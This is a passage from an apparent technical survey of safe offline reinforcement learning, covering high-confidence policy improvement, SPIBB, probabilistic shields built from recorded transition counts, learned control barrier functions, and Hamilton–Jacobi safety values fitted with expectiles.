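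The algorithm has to estimate the performance of a policy that has never run. For each recorded trajectory, it divides the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy by their probability under the behaviour policy, and multiplies the trajectory's return by this ratio. The average of these weighted returns estimates the new policy's performance, and a method from the same researchers' *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015) uses them to compute a lower confidence bound. The ratios can become very large, so a few trajectories can dominate the estimate. If the behaviour policy chose an action with probability 0.5 and the new policy would choose it with probability 0.9, that step contributes a factor of 1.8, and ten such steps multiply the return by 357.

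Testing many policies on the same data would also break the guarantee. If 20 bad policies each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. The algorithm therefore uses a fifth of the trajectories to pick one candidate and the rest to test it once. On a standard task in which a car must climb out of a valley, the strictest version found an improvement with 900 trajectories at δ = 0.05. Limiting how far the candidate could move from the initial policy reduced this to 400 trajectories.

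The paper also describes an incremental version, which learns online by running each policy that passes and collecting more data with it. Its guarantee applies to each update separately. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the bound on the risk over k updates from 2δ to kδ. At δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 1 after 20 updates and no longer guarantees anything.

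Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, extended the idea to other kinds of machine learning. They write a(D) for whatever algorithm a produces from data D, and g for a measure of undesirable behaviour that is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable. The algorithm must satisfy

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Such algorithms are called Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The constraint applies to the algorithm, so the algorithm's designer must ensure that the constraint holds, and the user only supplies g and δ.

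One example is insulin treatment for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy sets the dose before each meal, and g measures any increase in dangerously low blood sugar compared with the initial treatment. Across 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a treatment that increased dangerously low blood sugar, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. A similar standard algorithm often increased it, although its reward function penalised low blood sugar.

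### Improving on a baseline

In the diabetes example, the standard is the treatment already in use. Safe policy improvement makes this the general rule. It requires

Pr( J(π_new) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where π_b is the old policy, or baseline, and ζ is the loss of performance that the user will tolerate. The baseline is normally also the behaviour policy. Despite the name, a policy that is slightly worse than the baseline can count as a safe improvement.

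*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduced SPIBB, the best-known method. SPIBB builds a model of the system by counting how often each action led to each next state. Planning in such a model is risky because an action tried only twice looks certain to succeed if it worked both times. SPIBB therefore sets a minimum number of records, N∧. For any state-action pair with fewer records, the new policy keeps the baseline policy's probability for that action. In each state, the rest of the probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records.

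Suppose the baseline chooses actions A, B, C and D in some state with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The dataset records them 50, 30, 6 and 2 times, and the count threshold N∧ is 10. C and D fall below the threshold, so they keep their probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, whatever their estimated values. The remaining 0.7 goes to A or B, whichever has the higher estimated value. An unrecorded action therefore cannot gain probability from an overestimated value.

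A variant lets the new policy lower the probability of C and D but not raise it. In tests by Laroche and colleagues, the variant usually performed better and was safer, but the proof of safe improvement does not cover it.

The SPIBB experiments compared both versions of the algorithm with ordinary planning in a model estimated from counts in the data. The test was a five-by-five grid in which a move goes in the requested direction 75% of the time. The baseline's performance was 0.4, and the best possible was 0.6. Each experiment was repeated 100,000 times with fresh datasets, and the worst 1% of runs were averaged. Ordinary planning improved on the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced catastrophic policies, at times even with very large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data. In the worst 1% of runs, both versions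 of SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline, except that the proven version fell slightly below it with a low N∧ and only ten trajectories.

The theorem asks for far more data than these experiments used. To guarantee a loss of at most ζ, it needs

N∧ = 32 V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ),

where V is the largest possible return and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For this grid, with 25 states, four actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95 and ζ = δ = 0.1, that is about 32 million records of every state-action pair the policy may change. The experiments used thresholds of around 10 or 20. The theorem still holds at N∧ = 10, but only with a ζ of nearly 180, in a task where the return cannot exceed 1. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at such thresholds is therefore experimental.

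Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) tightened the bound in *More for Less*. Their proof splits an action with many possible outcomes into a chain of steps with two outcomes each, so the required number of records grows with the logarithm of the number of states rather than in proportion to it. With 100 states and otherwise the same settings, the bound still requires over 10 million records per pair. They call this infeasible in practice and, like earlier researchers, treat N∧ as a setting to tune.

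### When the baseline is dangerous

Safe policy improvement requires a new policy to be no worse than the baseline, which doesn't make it safe if the baseline is dangerous. If a warehouse robot injures someone once in 50 shifts under the baseline, a new policy with the same injury rate passes the test. Under SPIBB, if the baseline occasionally takes a harmful action and the dataset holds few records of it, the new policy must keep taking that action equally often.

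A policy can also score higher on a single reward while becoming less safe. For example, a robot that works faster may earn enough extra reward to offset more collisions. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) compares the new policy with the baseline on each reward and cost separately, and applies this method to drug treatment for sepsis. Under this method, working faster could not make up for more collisions, but the robot could still collide as often as before.

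This problem comes from the choice of standard, and the probabilistic definition allows other standards. In the 2015 algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, the standard ρ₋ can be any number, although their experiments set it to the initial policy's estimated performance. Satija and colleagues note that their method could also enforce an absolute limit and return no solution when the data cannot support that limit. A relative standard has an advantage where nobody has agreed on an acceptable level of harm. In sepsis treatment, for example, the new policy would replace physicians' current practice, so that practice is a natural point of comparison.

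### A shield from recorded counts

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds an absolute requirement to safe policy improvement. The user lists the unsafe states and the target states, and the system should reach a target without entering an unsafe state first. The method uses the dataset to compute a shield, a rule that limits the actions available in each state to those estimated to be safe enough.

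The first step is to work out how far the counts might be wrong. If the dataset holds N records of an action in some state, the fraction that led to a particular next state is an estimate of the true probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the estimate is within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.001, ln(2/δ) is about 7.6. The table shows the resulting margin on each side of the estimate, and the interval for an action that led to an unsafe state in 5% of its records.

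| Records N | Margin | Interval around 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0 to 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0 to 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 to 0.07 |

Making the margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many records. Increasing the confidence takes far fewer extra records, since lowering δ from 0.001 to one in a million only raises the margin at N = 1,000 from 0.06 to 0.09. This helps because all the intervals must be right at once, so the method divides the total allowance for error, 0.1 in the experiments, equally among all transitions. With 800 transitions, each gets 0.000125, and the margin at N = 100 rises from 0.19 to 0.22.

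The intervals form a model that should contain the true system with probability at least 0.9, though in the implementation this figure is only approximate for small N. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the recorded fraction, but Galesloot and colleagues centre each interval on an estimate that mixes the counts with a prior guess that all next states are equally likely.

The next step computes W(s), the probability of reaching a target safely from state s if the transition probabilities are as unfavourable as the intervals allow. W is 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe states. Elsewhere,

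W(s, a) = min over p of Σ p(s′) W(s′), and W(s) = max over a of W(s, a),

where p ranges over all probabilities that lie inside the intervals and add up to 1. A computer applies these equations repeatedly until the values settle. The shield then allows action a in state s only if W(s, a) > 1 − θ, where the user chooses the threshold θ.

Suppose θ = 0.2 and an action leads either to the target or into a hole, with 5% of its records ending in the hole. With 100 records, the worst-case probability of falling is 0.24, so W is 0.76 and the shield forbids the action. With 1,000 records, W is 0.89 and the shield allows it.

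Longer routes need more data because the worst-case risk compounds with each step. Suppose a corridor has ten steps with a hole beside each one, and the dataset contains no falls. With 1,000 records of each step, the worst-case risk per step is 0.06, and W at the entrance is only 0.53. With 10,000 records of each step, W is 0.82, just enough for θ = 0.2. Approving this route therefore takes about 100,000 accident-free records.

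### Policy improvement behind the shield

Galesloot and colleagues first apply the shield to the baseline. Forbidden actions get probability zero, and the allowed actions share the freed probability equally. In the earlier example, if the shield forbids D, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23. SPIBB then runs as before. C keeps its 0.23 because it has too few records, and the remaining 0.77 goes to the better of A and B. SPIBB now guarantees improvement relative to the shielded baseline, which may have a lower return than the original.

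All of this happens before deployment, whereas some shields act or change during operation. The finished policy contains no forbidden actions, so it needs no filter.

The safety theorem applies if every state has at least one action that passes the threshold. With probability at least 0.9, every allowed action then has a true chance of at least 1 − θ of leading safely to a target, provided the system takes the safest available actions afterwards. But the learned policy may not take those actions, because it maximises reward. Suppose a robot can choose at each step between a completely safe move and a faster one with a 10% risk of falling. With θ = 0.2 and precise estimates, the shield allows the fast move, since the robot could finish safely after it. A policy that makes the fast move ten times in a row falls with probability 65%.

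θ is therefore no limit on the risk of a whole episode. Galesloot and colleagues say openly that they disregard past risk to keep the computation tractable. A policy could keep track of how much risk remains, much as the method of Brahmanage and Kumar tracks a cost budget, but this would multiply the number of states.

### The four benchmarks

The experiments compare SPIBB and DUIPI, each with and without the shield. DUIPI is an older method that lowers the estimated value of uncertain actions. Each experiment ran 1,000 times.

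| Benchmark | States | Actions | N∧ | θ | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 50 | 4 | 3 | 0.2 | entering a trap |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | 5 | 7 | 0.2 | going over a waterfall |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | 4 | 3 | 0.2 | falling into a hole |
| Pacman | 117,649 | 4 | 3 | 0.01 | meeting a ghost |

(For the random decision processes in the first row, the paper's main text gives 100 states, while its table and appendix give 50.)

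The shield helped most with small datasets, both on average and in the worst ten of the 1,000 runs. In Pacman, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. With large datasets, the shielded and unshielded methods tended to perform similarly.

The paper measures safety by reward. Unsafe states carry a negative reward and all others a reward of zero or more, so a policy with negative performance must sometimes enter an unsafe state. The shielded methods' average performance stayed above zero in three benchmarks and started slightly below it in Random MDPs, where many actions can eventually lead to a trap. However, a positive average doesn't show that a policy is safe, because rewards for reaching the goal can outweigh occasional accidents. In Frozen Lake, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but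 never reached the goal. These policies are safe in the ordinary sense but fail the requirement to reach a target.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the shield's worst-case calculation. Unlike the unshielded methods, the shielded ones use information about which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. A simpler rule with the same information might achieve some of the same gains, but the paper does not test one.

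The theorem also may not apply in every state of these experiments. If no action passes the threshold, the implementation falls back on allowing the action with the highest W and any others close to it. In Pacman, θ is 0.01 and the error allowance of 0.1 is spread over more than 470,000 state-action pairs, so a move that could lead to an immediate collision needs about 80,000 records, none ending in a collision, before it can pass. In states where every move could lead to an immediate collision, a smaller dataset means that the fallback rule decides which moves are allowed, and that rule has no guarantee.

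### What the shield has to know

The method assumes that the user can list the unsafe states and knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. A possible transition that is absent from the data still gets a probability interval, so the shield accounts for unsafe transitions that were never recorded, while an impossible transition gets probability exactly zero. If the user didn't know which transitions were possible, we would have to assume in the worst case that every action had some chance of leading directly to every unsafe state. In a small grid, the map shows which transitions are possible, but for a patient or a car in traffic, working them out is a large part of the problem.

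The states must also be finite, and each must recur often enough to be counted. The braking vehicle from the first section has a continuous distance and speed, so the same state may never occur twice. Dividing each variable into 50 ranges gives 2,500 states, and recording each of four actions 10,000 times in every state would take 100 million records. Six variables would give more than 15 billion states. The ranges also introduce error, because what happens next depends on where the vehicle's distance and speed fall within them.

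Laroche and colleagues adapted SPIBB to continuous states by replacing exact counts with a measure of how many similar states the dataset contains. In a simulated helicopter task with 10,000 to 30,000 recorded transitions, a neural network trained this way beat the baseline on average, and with N∧ of at least 8 it also beat the baseline in the worst 10% of runs. The same network without SPIBB's rule did significantly worse than the baseline. The proof of safe improvement, however, covers only systems with a finite number of states.

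## Learning barrier functions from demonstrations and labelled states

When nobody can derive a barrier function by hand, a neural network can be trained to act as one. The network maps a state x to a number B(x), and training adjusts its parameters until B behaves like a barrier function on the recorded data. The result is only a candidate certificate, because B may not behave this way at states between the recorded ones.

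The four methods in this section train B in much the same way. They differ mainly in where they get examples of unsafe states, which hardly ever appear in data from a careful behaviour policy.

### The three terms of the loss

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far B is from meeting its requirements. Write [z]₊ for z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The usual loss is the weighted sum of three averages:

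- over safe states x, [ε₁ − B(x)]₊
- over unsafe states x, [ε₂ + B(x)]₊
- over recorded pairs (x, u), [ε₃ − (L_f B(x) + L_g B(x) u + κ(B(x)))]₊

The first term is zero when B is at least ε₁ on every safe state, and the second is zero when B is at most −ε₂ on every unsafe state. The third applies the barrier condition to the recorded actions. This is sufficient because the definition requires only that some allowed action satisfy the condition, and the recorded action is one. The margins ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are small positive numbers. Without them, a network that returned zero everywhere would have a loss of zero.

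The first two terms alone would train an ordinary classifier of safe and unsafe states. The third also takes into account how B changes over time, which matters for the braking vehicle from the first section. Suppose a careful driver is 7 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second, with the brakes fully on. The candidate B = d − 1 is positive here and negative beyond the 1-metre line, so it satisfies the first two terms. But its rate of change is −4 and κ(B) is 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the condition gives −1 and the third term penalises the candidate. The correct certificate, d − 1 − v²/4, gives +1 for the same transition. Accident-free records of careful driving can therefore provide evidence against a certificate that ignores speed.

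The third term requires f and g, so every method needs either a known model of the dynamics or one learned from the same data.

### The edge of the data as the boundary

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, fitted B to the trajectories of an expert who never violates the constraint, such as a careful human driver. They assumed known dynamics. Because these data contain no unsafe states, they placed a small ball around every recorded state and took the union of the balls as the region the data cover. They then sampled points from a thin layer around this region and labelled them unsafe. These points need no actions, because the third term applies only to the expert's records.

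B therefore has to change sign near the edge of the data, but it must do so gradually because the proof of validity depends on a limited slope. If B must rise from −0.3 to 0.1 and its slope is at most 4, unsafe and safe points must be at least 0.1 apart. The method drops the first requirement for recorded states too close to the edge, so the learned safe set is somewhat smaller than the region the expert visited.

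The first experiment used a system with two state variables, neither of which may exceed 1. The demonstrations circled the origin, and the learned safe set was a ring around it with an inner radius of about 0.23 and an outer radius of about 0.4. The method placed unsafe points along both the inner and outer edges of the data, so the learned set excluded the origin, even though the origin is well within the limits and the system comes to rest there when it receives no input.

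Robey and colleagues proposed a partial fix for this problem. If the learned safe set completely surrounds a safe region, a trajectory from that region must cross the safe set before reaching danger, and the filter can take over there. The method can then leave out the "artificial" unsafe points inside that region.

A second experiment used this fix with two simulated aircraft that had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. One dataset came from 400 runs of an automatic controller with a hand-derived barrier function, and the other from people who steered both aircraft in a browser game. In the tests, the aircraft started face to face, on a course that would have ended in a collision without a filter. From every starting position, both learned functions steered them apart. The learned functions were more cautious than the hand-derived one, which let the aircraft pass closer together. The unsafe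 examples were states with a separation of at most 0.55 units, chosen using the safety rule and not the edge of the data, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the edge can substitute for the rule.

*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to dynamics and measurements with bounded errors, and tested it on camera images in the driving simulator CARLA. According to Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, the newer version labels the outermost recorded states as unsafe instead of sampling points outside the data. Filling a layer with sampled points becomes inefficient when the state has many variables. However, the newer version labels some states that an expert safely visited as unsafe.

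### Unlikely actions

A robot that sees through a camera has no short list of state variables and no known f and g. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, also object that the search for the edge of the data does not scale to large datasets. Their method finds unsafe examples through actions:

1. Train a network to imitate the demonstrations. For each state, it gives a probability density over actions. This is called behaviour cloning.
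2. At each recorded state, draw random actions and keep those whose density is below a threshold p.
3. Use the dynamics model to predict where each of these unlikely actions leads after one time step, and label the resulting state unsafe.

The rest of the method is the three-term loss. If every demonstrator steers away from a wall, a turn towards the wall is unlikely, and the state just after it counts as unsafe. The state just after a turn into an empty side street would also count as unsafe if no demonstrator took that turn.

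For camera images, the method also trains an encoder that compresses each image into a few numbers and a dynamics model for those numbers. This model has the form f + gu, so the filter remains a quadratic program. Encoding an image and solving the program took less than 5 milliseconds. The demonstrations must not contain any state from which failure is inevitable, even if the failure comes later.

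Two simulated tasks tested the filter. In the first, seen from above, a round robot moved through a 10-by-10-metre room with a square obstacle. The data were 5,000 two-second trajectories of random actions, from which the researchers had removed every collision. In the second, a car with only a forward view drove around a corridor with four right-angled turns. The data were 450 five-second trajectories driven by hand. The reference controller drove straight on at 3.5 metres per second, so the filter had to supply all the steering.

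| | Room: time in violation | Room: intervention | Corridor: time in violation | Corridor: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| Strictest imitation filter | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| In-distribution barrier filter | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |

Intervention is the total squared change to the reference controller's actions. The imitation filter rejected actions that the behaviour-cloned model gave a low density. It intervened more and still collided more, although its model had access to the true state instead of images. An action can be common in the data and still start a path that leads out of the data, and a barrier function can account for this. Part of the gap may arise simply because the reference action went through unchanged when none of 200 sampled actions passed the imitation filter.

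The corridor result of 1.6% amounts to 0.8 seconds of wall contact in an average 50-second run. That is a large improvement on 40 seconds, but it does not meet the state-wise definition of safety. Castañeda and colleagues say that their training encourages the barrier conditions only at individual points and does not guarantee that the system stays within the data.

Researchers disagree on how to classify in-distribution barrier functions. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) lists them under safe imitation learning but places V-OCBF, the method of Tayal and colleagues, under offline safe reinforcement learning. The two are separated partly because in-distribution barrier functions are learned from data without rewards or costs.

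### Using failures and unlabelled states

Real records often contain mistakes, which the methods above would discard. A collision is clearly unsafe, but the moments before it are hard to label, because a better driver might still have avoided the collision from some of them. In *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025) labelled the collision state unsafe, left the nine time steps before it unlabelled, and inferred their labels during training.

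An unlabelled state counts as safe if some action leads from it to a state that resembles the training data and where B is positive. The resemblance is required because B may be wrong in unfamiliar states, and an offline learner cannot collect new data to check. The method trains two classifiers of safe and unsafe states, one lenient and one strict, and treats a state as out-of-distribution if they disagree. This test is imperfect because both classifiers can be confidently wrong about a state far from all the data.

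Another network, the actor, learns to propose the action that leads to the familiar state with the highest B, so the method does not have to try every action. If even this action fails the test, the method labels the state unsafe.

The third term of the loss also now uses the actor's action instead of the recorded one. When the vehicle that sets its speed directly is 3 metres from the wall, with B = d − 1 and κ(B) = 0.5B, the condition limits its speed to 1 metre per second. If one driver passed this point at 0.5 metres per second and another at 1.5, the usual third term penalises B for the second driver's speed, and training distorts a correct certificate to reduce the penalty. With the actor's action, the term penalises B only if even the safest available speed violates the condition.

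Castañeda and colleagues had argued instead for including every recorded action, to keep the set of permitted actions as large as the data allow. That makes sense when all the demonstrators can be trusted. When the records vary in quality, Yu and colleagues' argument is stronger, and their simulations support it. They tested three vehicle models among static obstacles, with 100 random scenarios per evaluation. The standard three-term method did worse with data from controllers with randomised settings than with data from a single controller, while the new method handled both kinds of data.

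The test on a real robot used 40 minutes of manual driving among pedestrians, of which about 15 minutes were successful and 25 were deliberately unsuccessful. The robot's speed was limited to 0.22 metres per second. At each step, the program sampled candidate actions, predicted their results, discarded those that led to negative B or to unfamiliar states, and picked the remaining one that made the most progress towards the goal. If no candidates remained, it returned an error.

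| Method | Successful runs out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' method | 28 |
| Standard navigation software, ROS 2 | 26 |
| Standard navigation software, ROS 1 | 24 |
| Repulsion from obstacles within 1.5 m | 24 |
| Standard three-term barrier function | 14 |

The advantage over the standard barrier function is too large to be luck, but the advantage over the better of the two standard navigation programs is two runs out of 30, which could easily be luck. Yu and colleagues traced all their failures to pedestrians who moved in ways absent from the training data. The method was given a model of the robot's own motion, but it could learn how pedestrians move only from the data.

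### Lowering B without an unsafe label

The last two methods can label a harmless state "unsafe" because it is unfamiliar, and they treat that label the same as one for a collision. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) uses a softer penalty instead. Its conservative control barrier function learns "safe" and "unsafe" from labelled trajectories of both kinds, and an additional term lowers B at states that random actions would reach.

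The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers value estimates for unrecorded actions. Let V be a set of random actions, drawn afresh for each safe state x, and let x_v be the state that the learned dynamics predict after action v. The added term is the average over the N safe states in the data:

L_c = (w_c / N) Σₓ τ ln Σᵥ exp( B(x_v) / τ ),

where w_c sets the weight of the term. The expression τ ln Σ exp(B/τ) is a soft maximum, which approaches the largest of the B values as the number τ gets smaller. (Here τ is a setting and not a trajectory.) For three predicted states with B values of 0.2, 0.5 and 1, it is 1.41 at τ = 0.7 and 1.00 at τ = 0.1. Minimising it pushes all three values down, but most of all the highest. At τ = 0.7, the state with B = 1 receives 55% of the total push and the state with B = 0.2 receives 18%.

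If a random action leads to a state like the recorded safe ones, the first loss term pushes B back up, but nothing offsets the downward push if the action leads to an unfamiliar state. B therefore tends to be lower in unfamiliar states, even though it has no fixed target there.

Conservative Q-learning also subtracts the value of the recorded actions, which here would be B at the recorded next state. Training could then reduce the loss by raising B at recorded states, regardless of their labels. Tabbara and Sibai prevent this by treating the subtracted value as a constant. In their image-based task, 47% of runs had collisions without this change, compared with 1.3% with it.

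That task was to reach a goal past a round obstacle, using 3,000 recorded trajectories of overhead images. In a simpler version, the filter received the position instead of images. In the other two tasks, Swimmer and Hopper from Safety Gymnasium, a violation means moving too fast. For the image task, the next table gives the percentages of runs with collisions and with successes, averaged over two imitation controllers. A run can count as both, because the robot may hit the obstacle and still reach the goal. For the other tasks, the table gives normalised cost and reward, averaged over five reference controllers.

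| Filter | Images: collisions / successes | Swimmer: cost / reward | Hopper: cost / reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 / 95 | 1.49 / 0.32 | 0.74 / 0.29 |
| Same loss without L_c | 11 / 73 | 2.34 / 0.26 | 0.39 / 0.27 |
| In-distribution barrier function | 12 / 97 | 5.10 / 0.39 | 2.23 / 0.35 |
| Conservative barrier function | 0 / 90 | 0.59 / 0.30 | 0.31 / 0.28 |

The conservative filter had the lowest cost in every column and reduced reward only slightly. Even with the filter, one of the five controllers exceeded the cost budget in both Safety Gymnasium tasks. In the image task, collisions occurred in 4% of runs with a third controller, which simply headed for the goal. L_c made no difference to safety in the simpler navigation task, where the filter had no collisions with or without it.

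The Swimmer and Hopper scores come from the best settings and the best saved version of each trained filter, including the filters from older methods. If these were chosen using test runs, a user with only a fixed dataset could not choose the same way and should expect somewhat worse results.

### What each method needs

| Method | Recorded data | Unsafe examples | Dynamics | Action in the third term |
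|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues | Safe expert trajectories | Points sampled around the edge of the data | Known | Recorded |
| Castañeda and colleagues | Safe demonstrations | States one unlikely action away | Learned from images | Recorded |
| Yu and colleagues | Successes and collisions, partly labelled | Collisions, and unlabelled states with no familiar safe successor | Given model of the robot | Chosen by the actor |
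| Tabbara and Sibai | Safe and unsafe trajectories, labelled | Recorded unsafe states | Learned | Recorded |

It is easy to label a state safe when failure is already unavoidable. For example, a label based on distance alone would be "safe" even for the vehicle from the first section that could no longer stop in time. No function can then satisfy all three terms along the vehicle's path, because the barrier condition does not allow B to go from positive to negative. The first two methods in the table avoid this problem by requiring data without such states, and the third by leaving the last steps before a collision unlabelled. In Swimmer and Hopper, Tabbara and Sibai label a state unsafe only if the speed is already over the limit, so a state just below the limit would count as safe even if exceeding the limit were unavoidable.

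### Unfamiliar or unsafe?

Tayal and colleagues criticise such methods for relying on the distribution of the demonstrations and therefore underestimating the true safe set. A state may be missing from the data because it is dangerous or because the demonstrators had no reason to go there.

The ring that Robey and colleagues learned is a clear case, since its hole contains the system's resting point. Yang and Sibai provide independent evidence. They tested Lindemann and colleagues' newer version of that method on a simulated robot that had to get past a round obstacle. The robot could stop instantly, so every position outside the obstacle was safe. The filter learned with this method caused no collisions, but the robot reached its goal in only 9.8% of runs, compared with 86.2% for a filter trained with correct labels, which also caused no collisions.

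The reply is that there is no basis for trusting a filter where it has no data. Both B and the learned dynamics are extrapolated there, and a high value of B may be as accidental as the overestimated rewards in offline Q-learning. Tabbara and Sibai's experiments support this. Without L_c, their filter made Swimmer less safe than having no filter, and adding L_c brought the average cost within the budget. The real robot's failures among unfamiliar pedestrians are also consistent with this.

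The strength of the reply depends on what is unknown. In the ring example, the dynamics and the limits were known everywhere, so nothing about the origin was uncertain and there was no reason to exclude it. A filter that learns its dynamics from images cannot reliably predict what will happen in a part of the room that its training data does not cover. Caution is justified there, but that does not mean the state should have the same label as a collision.

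The label matters because a barrier filter also pushes the system out of places where B is negative. If the state is harmless and the slope of B there is meaningless, the push may lead into real danger. This would explain why average cost rose when Tabbara and Sibai labelled as unsafe every state that a random action could reach from a safe state, the most cautious labelling possible. The cost rose from 1.49 without a filter to almost 7 with one in Swimmer, and from 0.74 to between 1.0 and 1.9 in Hopper, depending on the size of the network.

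Contradictory labels are another part of the explanation. When recorded trajectories lie close together, one step from a safe state often lands on another safe state, which is then labelled both safe and unsafe. If the loss terms for the two labels have equal weights and margins of ε, their sum is 2ε for every value of B between −ε and ε, so the data no longer determine which side of the boundary the state is on. In Tabbara and Sibai's simpler navigation task, where trajectories were dense, there was a collision in every run that paired the in-distribution filter with the controller that headed straight for the goal. Yang and Sibai found the same overlap in two of their tasks, and expect it to matter less when the state has many variables and the data are sparser.

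The criticism that these methods shrink the safe set is therefore right in some cases but understates the problem in others. A safe set that is too small makes a robot slow or useless, but wrong labels can also make it crash. In Yang and Sibai's tests on a simulated quadrotor, the newer version of Robey and colleagues' method had a collision rate of 75% and the in-distribution method 66%, compared with 1.5% for a filter trained with correct labels. Caution also doesn't always shrink the set much. In Tayal and colleagues' comparison, the conservative function had a measured safe-set volume of 91%, close to the 93% of their own method.

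Yang and Sibai propose looking for regions the expert avoids, rather than all regions missing from the demonstrations. They simulate where the reference controller would go and compare its path with the expert's. If the controller's path crosses a region that the expert goes around, the region is probably unsafe. If neither path goes near a region, the comparison provides no evidence that it is unsafe. On the quadrotor, this reduced collisions to 17%. The approach needs known dynamics and new simulated trajectories, so it does not work from a fixed dataset alone. It can also wrongly treat a region as unsafe when the expert avoided it for some other reason.

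## Learning a safety value by working backwards through recorded transitions

The methods in the previous section need examples of unsafe states, and when the data contain none, most of them infer that a state is dangerous from a lack of records. Another family of methods needs only a way to recognise a violation when it occurs. These methods work backwards from violations through the recorded transitions to find which earlier states lead to a violation and which still allow it to be avoided.

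The designer supplies a margin ℓ(x), which is negative if the state x violates the safety constraint and zero or more otherwise. Tayal and colleagues use the distance to the obstacle's centre minus the obstacle's radius in one task, and the speed limit minus the current speed in others.

### The worst margin on the best path

The Hamilton–Jacobi safety value of a state is the worst margin the system will meet if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

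B(x) = max over policies of min over times t of ℓ(x_t), starting from x₀ = x.

B is the value V_h from the state-wise definition by Keswani and colleagues with the sign reversed, so the viable set is the set of states with B ≥ 0. From a state with negative B, a violation is unavoidable, even if the state's own margin is still large.

For the braking vehicle from the first section, ℓ is d − 1 and B is the certificate from that section, d − 1 − v²/4. When there are disturbances such as wind, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the value more strictly, assuming that the controller chooses the best actions under the worst possible disturbance.

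In continuous time, B solves a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, a type of partial differential equation. Engineers who know the dynamics can solve it on a grid of states if the state has only a few variables, but with more variables the grid becomes too large, as it did for the shield based on recorded counts.

Recorded data call for a different form, a recursion:

B(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of B(x′) },

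where x′ is the next state after action u (and no longer the rate of change of x). The worst margin from x onwards is either the margin at x or the worst margin after the next step, whichever is lower.

For example, suppose one recorded robot went from A to C and then into a wall, and another went from D through C to safety. The margin is −1 at the wall and 1 everywhere else. The best recorded action at C leads to safety, so B(C) = 1, and A, which leads to C, also gets 1. The only robot that started at A crashed, but a new one could follow the first path to C and the second path from there. A method that labelled each state by the outcome of its own trajectory would label A unsafe. Without the second robot's data, C would get −1 and, one sweep later, so would A.

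An exact solution of the recursion is also a discrete-time barrier function. B(x) never exceeds the maximum of B(x′), so some action always keeps B from falling, and the barrier condition only requires that B not fall too fast.

### An expectile instead of the maximum

An offline learner cannot take the maximum safety value over all actions, because the data do not show where unrecorded actions lead. It could take the maximum over recorded actions only, but a continuous state rarely appears twice, so there is usually only one action to choose from. A neural network trained with ordinary squared error pools similar states but averages their outcomes, so it learns how safe the system was under the behaviour policy instead of how safe it could be.

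Kostrikov, Nair and Levine solved the same problem for rewards with expectiles in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021). The squared error (y − m)² between a recorded outcome y and the network's estimate m gets weight τ if y is above m and 1 − τ if it is below. The τ-expectile is the m that minimises the average weighted error. At τ = 0.5 the expectile is the mean, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the highest outcome in the data.

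Suppose the data contain two actions from some state, equally often, and they lead to values of −1 and +1. The mean is 0 and the maximum is 1. The 0.9-expectile is the m at which the weighted errors balance,

0.9 (1 − m) = 0.1 (m + 1),

so m = 0.8. The network gets close to the maximum without ever evaluating an action that nobody took.

The result also depends on how often each action occurs in the records. If the unsafe action has an outcome of −1 and the safe action +1, the expectile is positive only when the safe action makes up more than 1 − τ of the records. At τ = 0.9, a safe action that makes up 5% of the records gives an expectile of −0.36, so the learner counts the state as unsafe although a safe action exists. When Tayal and colleagues raised τ from 0.5 to 0.99 in their vehicle task, the learned safe set grew.

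The calculation assumes that the controller can choose between the two outcomes. If only one action was available and a gust of wind decided the outcome, no controller can secure the +1, and 0.8 is too optimistic. Kostrikov and colleagues noticed this problem of "lucky" samples and fixed it with a second function, Q(x, u), which averages over the outcomes of each action using ordinary squared error. The value of x is then an expectile of Q over the recorded actions. In the gust example, both Q and the value of the state are 0.

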